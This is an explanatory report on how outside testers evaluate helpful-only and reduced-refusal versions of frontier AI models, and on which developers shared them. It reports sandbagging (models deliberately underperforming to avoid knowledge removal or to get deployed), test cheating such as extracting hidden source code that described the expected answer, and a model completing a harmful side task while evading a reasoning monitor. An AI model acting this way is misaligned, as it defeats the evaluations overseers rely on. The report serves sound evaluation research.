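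Khursheed and colleagues then trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general skills. The models were first trained to imitate the examples and then rewarded for complying. Many of the same problems appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training continued. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models didn't become severely misaligned, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause.

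Starting from a base model instead of a safety-trained one often made the misalignment worse. This counts against the idea that building a variant from an early checkpoint gives a cleaner result than removing refusals later.

Two training methods reduced the side effects, making the models less misaligned and more consistent, though they still often supported users' delusions. In both, the researchers trained models to answer questions in keeping with a document they had written describing the character of a model that helps with everything. In one, they also added synthetic documents based on the same text. However, the models trained on the synthetic documents deliberately underperformed on arithmetic more often than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Occasionally they did so without having been given any goal, and their reasoning cited being deployed or avoiding the removal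 of knowledge as the aim. A version with a steadier character could therefore be worse for capability testing.

The researchers can't explain why the existing models differed so much, because the developers have not published their training methods. The researchers' own models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other. A search for hidden triggers of misalignment found none that worked consistently, which makes concealed problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

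### Why the score is not a ceiling

A helpful-only score can underestimate what someone could get out of the released model, for reasons unrelated to refusals. One is that testers may put in too little effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI tests in simulated computer networks, where raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound.

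The prompt can matter as much as the budget. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. Its success rate rose from close to zero with the standard prompt to 9.2% with a prompt found by automated search. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a similar test helped less and made the model decline the side task more often, so extra training doesn't always draw out more ability.

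An early snapshot may lack skills that the model acquired later, and it may still refuse some requests. Anthropic checked for refusals and deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version. Another Claude model scored each transcript, and a researcher read the nine that it flagged. In six of them, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In two others, it had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening and reasoned that it should not try too hard to make them do so.

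Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions. The hesitation didn't appear to make the work materially worse, the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers, and several of the most important tests involved tasks that did not look harmful. These are good reasons, but the check could only find hesitation that the model wrote down and the grading model detected. A similar review of 500 helpful-only transcripts from Mythos 5.1 found no signs of deliberate underperformance that would have changed the results.

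Sandbagging is harder to rule out because the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores could lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model answered every question correctly in both variants of the question-and-answer test. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none without that information. This suspicion might partly explain its correct answers.

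Removing refusals can also increase sandbagging, as Khursheed and colleagues found with Opus 4.5. They gave the model a goal and information suggesting that a high arithmetic score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of accuracy. Because the model had been assigned a goal, the result doesn't show that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged in ordinary capability tests.

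Scores can also be too high, because models, including helpful-only ones, can exploit flaws in the tests. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from such exploits, and excluding them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

The evaluator's version also differs from what an attacker would have. Someone who jailbreaks the released model gets its final skills, but has to keep the jailbreak working and get past the filters, so they may achieve less than the helpful-only score suggests. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on specialist data and spend months and far more computing power on a single goal, so they might achieve more than the score suggests, even if the evaluators did their work well.

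### Deception and other tendencies

A difference of a few points between the variant's score and the released model's may be tolerable in a capability test. Results on deception are more easily distorted, because training that changes a model's refusals can also change its other behavior.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) studied how training on bad answers in a narrow field makes a model behave maliciously elsewhere. In one experiment, they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. OpenAI reports that the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version of the model. Two versions of a model can therefore react differently to the same further training.

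Anthropic found less difference between the two versions of Mythos 5. It ran about 1,450 simulated investigations on each and saw few significant shifts in safety-related behaviour. The helpful-only version largely kept the ordinary model's low rate of unprompted harmful actions. But it was less consistent, and often acknowledged that an AI should not help with a request and then helped anyway. Anthropic didn't give them interactive sandboxes in this shortened audit, so the results are weaker evidence about how the models behave when they can run code and operate a computer.

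The shift was therefore small in one model and large in others, and an evaluator can't tell from the label "helpful-only" which to expect. The released version is the right one for deception tests, but a short set is also worth running on the helpful-only version, because its capability scores are unreliable if it misleads its testers. How outsiders should test for misalignment is unsettled, and OpenAI explicitly leaves the question open in its playbook.

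### Checks of equivalence

The most useful check is to run both versions on harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones, such as planning ordinary laboratory work or fixing software. OpenAI's two biology tests of Astra partly took this approach, and neither version consistently performed better.

Small tests can miss a real difference. If two versions each score about 70% on 400 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of around six percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the gap chance could produce falls to about three points. Comparing the versions question by question usually narrows it further.

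The tasks should include long ones that use tools. According to Anthropic, in one of the 500 Mythos 5.1 transcripts the helpful-only model wrote a malformed tool request and then began writing gibberish. A rare fault like this would barely affect a quiz score but could end a task with hundreds of steps. Even a perfect match on harmless tasks would not rule out a weakness limited to the dangerous field, where safety training may have taught the model to be vague.

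An evaluator therefore also needs the refusal rate on the dangerous tasks themselves, measured with more than a yes-or-no count. The grading scale in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* has four categories: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Unhelpful compliance would cover answers like those of the abliterated Qwen. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers graded four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts, with separate scores for safety and helpfulness. They scored helpfulness only for safe answers, however, and a dangerous-capability test would need to score it for unsafe ones too. Reading a sample of the model's reasoning would add evidence of hesitation that the final answers don't show.

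The developer should also disclose how it made the version. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards, the budget, and how they checked for refusals and sandbagging. For a helpful-only model, readers would also need to know the method used to make it, how far the snapshot was from the end of training, in which fields the developer reduced refusals, and what training followed. Evaluators often have too little time with a model to work this out themselves. The developer can provide these details and the matched scores without publishing instructions for removing refusals.

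## What outside testers have found with reduced safeguards

Developers seldom publish such details about the versions they give outside testers, and they often do not say which version produced a given score. Readers may then learn a good deal about the model from the results, but little about whether reducing its refusals made a difference. OpenAI's account of the government tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 has this gap, although it is otherwise fairly detailed.

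The British and American institutes had tested models together before the GPT-5.5 tests. UK AISI lists joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and of OpenAI's o1, published on 18 December 2024. Both took place before the models were deployed.

### The GPT-5.5 cyber tests

UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 two kinds of cyber test. In the narrow tasks, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single, self-contained target. In the cyber ranges, it has to chain many such steps together across a simulated network. OpenAI published these results alongside those of GPT-5.4:

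| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Expert tasks, success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| 32-step corporate network, completed from start to finish | 1 of 10 attempts | Never |

GPT-5.5 also solved all the easier narrow tasks. Its pass@5 score on expert tasks was the highest UK AISI had recorded, and its pass@1 score was the second highest.

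Pass@5 is the better guide to what an attacker could do if they can fail several times without being noticed, and pass@1 is the better guide if they get only one chance. If GPT-5.5 had had the same two-in-three chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved more than 99% of the tasks within five attempts. The actual figure is lower because the model solved some tasks reliably and others rarely or never.

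The margins are wide because the test is small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of expert tasks, but the pass@5 scores and their margins exactly match what 19 and 15 solved tasks out of 21 would produce with 95% confidence intervals. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 solved only four more tasks than GPT-5.4. Even if it also solved everything GPT-5.4 did, the gap could be due to chance. If two equally able models differed on four tasks, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved all four. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, but within the margin of error.

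These scores are again lower bounds, since performance was still rising at UK AISI's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges. Some of the narrow tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes UK AISI runs with a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. It also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth once UK AISI removed the limit.

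The 32-step range, called "The Last Ones", starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts under these conditions, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. GPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

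Later reports give other figures for the same model on the same range. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 puts GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, and UK AISI puts it at 3 of 10. A different checkpoint, new runs or changed settings could explain the differences, which are well within what chance would produce. But a reader comparing figures from separate reports could mistake them for a trend.

The range is also easier than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, and the weaknesses it has to find are common ones, such as unpatched software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. There are no active defenders. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a test of another model on the same range, adds that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. An attack that succeeds on the range might therefore be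 discovered and stopped on a real network.

UK AISI said only that the result may indicate that GPT-5.5 can attack small company networks with weak security by itself, once someone has given it access. GPT-5.5 failed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. That failure is weak evidence about industrial systems in particular, because Mythos Preview also failed this range at first and got stuck in its ordinary IT part.

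CAISI's cyber results point in the same direction but don't include numbers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and a vulnerability-finding test. CAISI's specialists also probed the model by hand and found it marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex at identifying flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. Since they could switch to the reduced-refusal checkpoint, refusals alone are unlikely to explain why the improvement looked small.

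### Scores without a version

UK AISI had both the launch version of GPT-5.5 and a checkpoint with reduced refusals, but OpenAI attributes the scores only to "the model". If the launch version scored 90.5%, refusals can have lowered its score only slightly, and the reduced-refusal checkpoint was hardly needed for these tasks. If the reduced-refusal checkpoint scored 90.5%, the launch version might have done just as well or far worse. UK AISI might also have switched between versions, as CAISI's specialists did, in which case the score doesn't measure either version alone.

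The comparison with GPT-5.4 has the same problem, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the older model's 71.4% came from a version with reduced refusals. If it came from the ordinary version, some of the apparent progress could be due to fewer refusals rather than greater skill. The nine failed attempts on the corporate network are also ambiguous, since an attempt counts as a failure whether the model refused partway through or lacked the skill to finish.

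The results therefore show that GPT-5.5 was at least this capable when UK AISI tested it, but not that the reduced-refusal checkpoint revealed anything testers would have missed with the launch version. CAISI's specialists did need the checkpoint, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they needed it or what the checkpoint did for them in those cases.

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, leave similar gaps. UK AISI had early access and saw a large improvement. The model completed the 32-step network in 7 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished. On expert tasks it scored 95.0%, against 85.0% for GPT-5.5, though OpenAI doesn't state whether these percentages are for one attempt or five. OpenAI also doesn't state which version UK AISI used, so the results can't count as evidence about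 reduced safeguards.

METR (2026) reported after its test that OpenAI had given it both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It did not say which version produced its time-horizon figures, but the model's cheating was a much bigger problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was caught cheating at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

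| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Removing refusals would not have helped, because the model was attempting the tasks, but not in the way METR intended. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem isn't confined to METR's tasks.

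Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It also solved expert narrow tasks 73% of the time. These results are harder to classify because UK AISI doesn't describe the state of the model's safeguards during the tests. Anthropic has since written, in an assessment of security incidents during its cyber evaluations, that such tests normally run without the cyber safeguards on its released models. UK AISI may well have had the same arrangement, but even then "cyber safeguards" could mean only the filters, with the trained refusals still in place.

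Test results can depend on a snapshot's age as well as its refusals. When UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the success rate on the corporate network rose from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. The newer checkpoint also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had failed to do. With so few attempts, some of the rise could be luck, but completing the industrial range suggests a real gain.

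Evaluators can fix much of this in their own reports. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots without filters or safety fine-tuning. It commits to disclosing which configuration it had for each evaluation and to saying publicly when its access was too limited to support a judgement. So its biology tests are the best public evidence on what a helpful-only version adds.

### Biology tests

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 in biology as well as cybersecurity, again with a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals. Together with other parts of the US government, it examined whether the model could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, the tests did not indicate a broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of the previous year's GPT-5.

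The reduced-refusal checkpoint makes this negative finding more credible, but the comparison may still have been uneven. The older model was helpful-only, while the newer one may have declined some requests, which would probably have led CAISI to underestimate the progress between them. The word "broad" also leaves room for gains in particular areas. OpenAI published neither scores nor a description of the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check how large any such gains were.

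SecureBio has tested three successive OpenAI models. In April it tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the trained refusals intact. The refusals hardly affected the tests that used written questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, the later of the two checkpoints refused none and scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Refusals interfered more with agent tasks. They limited the protein-design results, and GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the time on a test of evading DNA screening.

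In conversations with GPT-5.5, two of SecureBio's three specialists also could not assess the model's knowledge of their own areas of virology because it kept refusing. They were presumably best placed to notice dangerous knowledge in those areas. SecureBio still concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was a critical concern, but it based this conclusion partly on what it had been unable to find out.

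SecureBio's specialists had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and their findings were more specific. SecureBio reported that the model meaningfully helped experts with dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Without the filters, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how different mutations would affect a virus's pandemic potential. It still needed human input because its judgement was limited. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found that the people the model could substantially help include laboratory experts with little computational experience. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more capable than GPT-5.5, so better access doesn't fully explain the clearer findings.

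The strongest case for a helpful-only version comes from the same round of tests. The launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright, while the railfree version set a record on it. The two versions were much closer on ReproBAIT, a harmless-looking task in which an agent must rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82% of the original tools' performance, apparently for the launch candidate, and OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree version.

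OpenAI's summary is less clear about the written tests. It attributes the record scores to "either" GPT-5.6 Sol or its railfree version and lists only the best configuration's result on each test. SecureBio's own post says the launch candidate beat every earlier model on three of the four tests, so those three records did not depend on removing refusals.

SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-6 Astra with the filters off: an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one. For most of SecureBio's results, published in September, OpenAI states which version was tested.

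| Test | Astra version | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Pre-release | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| World-Class Bio (rare specialist knowledge) | Pre-release | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| ReproBAIT, six tasks | Helpful-only | 83% | 69% |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Helpful-only | 0.728 | 0.726 (helpful-only) |

Astra scored six points lower than its predecessor on World-Class Bio, a difference of about six of the test's 96 questions. The drop may partly reflect which questions Astra refused, because the score comes from the pre-release checkpoint and is refusal-corrected. Running the helpful-only checkpoint on the same questions would have shown whether Astra knew less than its predecessor.

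The ReproBAIT comparison has the opposite weakness. Astra's 83% is for the helpful-only version, but OpenAI doesn't say which version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69%. Readers can't use Sol's 82% from the earlier report instead, because it appears to come from a different set of tasks. Sol's launch candidate had been willing to do the task, so refusals are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 14 points, and most of it is probably real progress.

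Only the screening test compares two helpful-only versions, and the two scored almost the same. Astra's score beat the previous record by 0.002. A single answer was more interesting because it was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks both for its strategy and for getting the DNA fragments past the screening. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability and left open whether it would work in practice.

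Evaluators could have obtained some results without a helpful-only version. For example, both the ordinary and helpful-only Astra checkpoints designed plausible proteins within the test's limits on time and computing power, which no earlier model had done in SecureBio's testing.

### Effects on ratings, safeguards and releases

Few of these results can be traced to a decision by the developer. OpenAI rates its models against two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

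OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. UK AISI's range results could hardly have raised that rating, since success against an undefended network is not evidence about well-protected ones. To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI relied on its own tests, in which GPT-5.5 failed to produce a complete working attack against widely used, hardened software. In biology, CAISI's finding of no broad increase gave OpenAI no reason to go beyond the High rating and the safeguards that came with it.

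With GPT-5.5, OpenAI added safeguards restricting large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the chaining of exploits. OpenAI says capability test results led it to focus on these. UK AISI's range measures something close to exploit chaining, so its result may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't separate the influence of outside tests from that of its own. The only change OpenAI clearly made in response to an outside tester came after UK AISI successfully attacked the safeguards, not after a capability test.

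GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government affecting when a model was released. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and at the government's request it first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did not say what evidence prompted the request, so it is unclear whether tests with reduced refusals contributed to the delay. METR's evaluation did not change OpenAI's rating. METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, because its own measurement was so uncertain. METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

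*Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. In one, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI also drew on tests by Irregular, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone would have supported the Critical rating less strongly than OpenAI's own did. OpenAI does not say in its summary of Irregular's work whether the model had reduced refusals.

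OpenAI also did not wait for outside testers before acting on Astra's cyber abilities. When it announced its preparations, it already had monitoring in place across training and evaluation, while government agencies and safety organisations had yet to do their testing. In biology, OpenAI mentions external testing as one of its inputs, but SecureBio's new record on DNA screening did not change Astra's High rating.

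Outside testers' results may influence private discussions more than these documents show. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should disclose how test results inform their decisions. If OpenAI had done so for GPT-5.5, readers could tell whether UK AISI's result on the corporate network changed anyone's mind.

Governments can also use the results even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI tracks AI progress in cybersecurity to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on their defences.

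## Which developers have shared these models, and with whom

There is no complete public list of the outsiders who have used AI models without safety training. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, comes closest to providing one because it asks the companies about outside testing. System cards, company posts and press reports supply some of the missing names. OpenAI appears in these sources far more often than any other developer, partly because it discloses more.

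### The Future of Life Institute survey

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks each company what access it gave outside evaluators before releasing its most capable model. The company picks the highest level that any evaluator had from five options: the ordinary API, the API with its filters off, a "helpful-only" or base model, fine-tuning without safety checks, or direct access to the model's weights or internal activity. The institute adds what it finds in published documents. The November 2025 edition covers eight developers, and the July 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers nine.

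| Developer | Deepest access, November 2025 | Longest access | Deepest access, July 2026 | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks | GPT-5.5: helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks |
| xAI | Grok 4: helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | Grok 4.1: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: helpful-only or base model | Not disclosed | GLM-5: no outside testing | None |
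| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: filters off | 3–5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: filters off | 2–3 weeks |
| Meta | Llama 4: not disclosed | Not disclosed | Muse Spark: helpful-only or base model | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: snapshots, level not disclosed | Not disclosed | Claude Opus 4.7: checkpoints, level not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | R1: not disclosed | Not disclosed | V4: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
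| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: not disclosed | Not disclosed | Qwen 3.5 Max: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | Mistral Large 3: not disclosed | Not disclosed |

"Not disclosed" means that the institute reports no answer, and the developer may still have shared a model. In 2025 the missing answer mattered less for Meta and DeepSeek than it would for a developer of closed models, because both had published the weights of the models in question and anyone could remove the refusals with further training.

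The survey groups helpful-only and base models into one level, so xAI and Z.ai could have shared either kind. OpenAI's 2026 answer suggests that companies may also choose this level for reduced-refusal checkpoints. OpenAI chose it for GPT-5.5, but the model's system card lists only launch versions, checkpoints with reduced refusals and checkpoints with the filters off in its description of outside capability tests. Either some evaluator had a helpful-only GPT-5.5 that the card leaves out, or OpenAI picked the closest option on the form.

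xAI answered separate questions about the deepest and the longest access, and its two answers may refer to different evaluators. Its reply therefore doesn't show that anyone had a helpful-only Grok 4 for five weeks. One evaluator might have had the ordinary version for that long while another used a less restricted one for a day.

For most of these answers, the only evidence is the companies' own statements. The answers also affect the companies' grades, which gives a company some reason to choose the most favorable description. In 2025 neither xAI nor Google named its testers, so outsiders could not ask the testers to confirm what they had received.

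Some developers changed their answers between editions of the Future of Life Institute's survey. In July 2025 xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing. Four months later it reported giving outside evaluators access to a helpful-only or base model, and it did not return the 2026 survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu AI, first reported sharing a model with its filters off, but its comment said only that it intended to share the model. It declined to name the recipients.

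In November 2025 Z.ai reported giving the deeper level of access to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under a Chinese government ministry. In 2026 Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing. The institute that published this answer lists it under GLM-5, but the printed questionnaire still refers to GLM-4.6, the model Z.ai had earlier said it shared. So a developer's answer about one release is a poor guide to its general policy.

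### OpenAI's recipients

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it intends to release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it provides deeper access, including to helpful-only models, when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, the organisations testing biology and cybersecurity used versions with and without "safety mitigations", which could mean the filters alone or the trained refusals as well. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations in that document, but the Future of Life Institute's list for those fields includes SecureBio and Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular.

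OpenAI is more explicit about a panel of biology experts who used a helpful-only model in the assessments of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts devised biological scenarios, worked through them from start to finish, and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model gave detailed help with each step or only summaries. It doesn't say who the experts were or how long they had. They contributed to OpenAI's own assessment and did not publish a separate one.

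UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards for the same two products between May and August 2025. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI gave the institute models stripped of any guardrails, along with prototype safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the stripped models as "helpful-only variants". The institute probably wanted them because a model that doesn't refuse can produce harmful answers on demand, which testers can use to check whether the filters catch them.

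The evidence that CAISI has had access to a helpful-only model is indirect. When CAISI tested GPT-5.5 in biology, it used a helpful-only GPT-5 for comparison, so it had presumably tested that version or received results from it.

METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate the model directly, because METR lacked the capacity and had already begun a longer project with OpenAI on the risks of automated AI research and loss of control.

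OpenAI has also shared test results in place of a modified model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated that work, so over several weeks OpenAI sent outside reviewers its methods and records of the test runs. It changed the final fine-tuning procedure in response to their comments. This kind of review can find flaws in a test without giving more people access to a dangerous version, but the reviewers have to rely on the developer's data.

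### Anthropic's snapshots

Anthropic makes helpful-only models and relies on them in its own tests, but it is unclear whether any independent evaluator has received one. The Future of Life Institute's two latest editions and the press accounts of government testing describe only ordinary model snapshots, in one case with some safeguards turned off.

Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research each a pre-release snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test for misaligned behaviour. A helpful-only version would have been the wrong choice for these tests. Anthropic later gave UK AISI pre-release checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7 for cyber and alignment tests, with full access to the model's written reasoning in the alignment tests. In its 2026 survey response, Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester and described its publication terms, but the published answers include nothing from Anthropic about the level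 of access.

CyberScoop reports that American and British government researchers used Claude "at different stages of development". That could include a version from before safety training, but it could just as well mean several nearly finished versions. The researchers also attacked successive versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the filters had to be on for those tests.

The least restricted access publicly documented was to Claude Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI had switched off the provider's cyber safeguards for the tests in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. If those safeguards were only filters, the model could still have refused requests.

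Some people who were neither permanent Anthropic staff nor independent evaluators may have used helpful-only Claude models. Anthropic gave helpful-only snapshots of Mythos 5 to biology experts and to participants in its trials, some of whom may have been from outside the company. Khursheed and colleagues studied helpful-only versions of three Claude models, but did so partly through a fellowship that Anthropic runs.

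Anthropic's commercial partners can receive a less restricted model than the public does. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI did not receive the model for testing before the launch, amid British concern about American protectionism.

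### Google and Meta

Google gave outside testers Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters relevant to their field. It named three of the testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The tests covered weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. The model still had its trained refusals, so the testers may have met the same obstacle as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5.

Meta named eight organisations that worked on Muse Spark. It reported that the deepest access it gave was to a helpful-only or base model, but didn't say which organisations had it. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they needed a version with safeguards. The less restricted version more likely went to a group measuring capability, such as Irregular in cybersecurity or one of the four organisations working on biological risks.

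### Named recipients and their access

The table below lists the main cases where the recipient is known. "Not disclosed" means the source in the last column doesn't give the information.

| Date | Developer and model | Recipient | Version shared | Length of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | Helpful-only | Not disclosed, within a project of about four months | CyberScoop; Burges Salmon |
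| 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Panel of unnamed experts | Helpful-only | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots, state of refusals not disclosed | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute |
| By November 2025 | Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | Helpful-only or base model | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute |
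| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Launch version and reduced-refusal checkpoint | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints, filters off | 2–9 April | OpenAI |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints, state of refusals not disclosed | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute |
| By June 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Relevant filters off | 2–3 weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
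| By June 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo Research and five others | Helpful-only or base model for at least one | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Two ordinary checkpoints and a helpful-only version, filters off | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and a helpful-only version | Not disclosed by OpenAI | METR; OpenAI |
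| Mid-2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off, state of refusals not disclosed | Not disclosed | eWeek |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Ordinary checkpoint, helpful-only checkpoint for biology and two safeguarded set-ups | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Not disclosed | "Limited" | OpenAI |

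OpenAI is the only developer that clearly gave a named evaluator a helpful-only model. The recipients were UK AISI, SecureBio and METR, so they did not have to be government bodies. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio received a version with only the filters removed, but for the next model it received a helpful-only version.

Less has been published about contracted security firms' access to these models. OpenAI published detailed results from Irregular for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't say whether Irregular tested versions with reduced refusals. The named recipients include no university groups.

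These groups also differ in their financial ties to the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI, UK AISI and METR had no financial ties to it or material commercial dependency on it. It did not say the same of Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It also gives them credit to cover the cost of running its models, but does not count this as a financial tie. Google also pays its testers, and says it checks their independence before they start.

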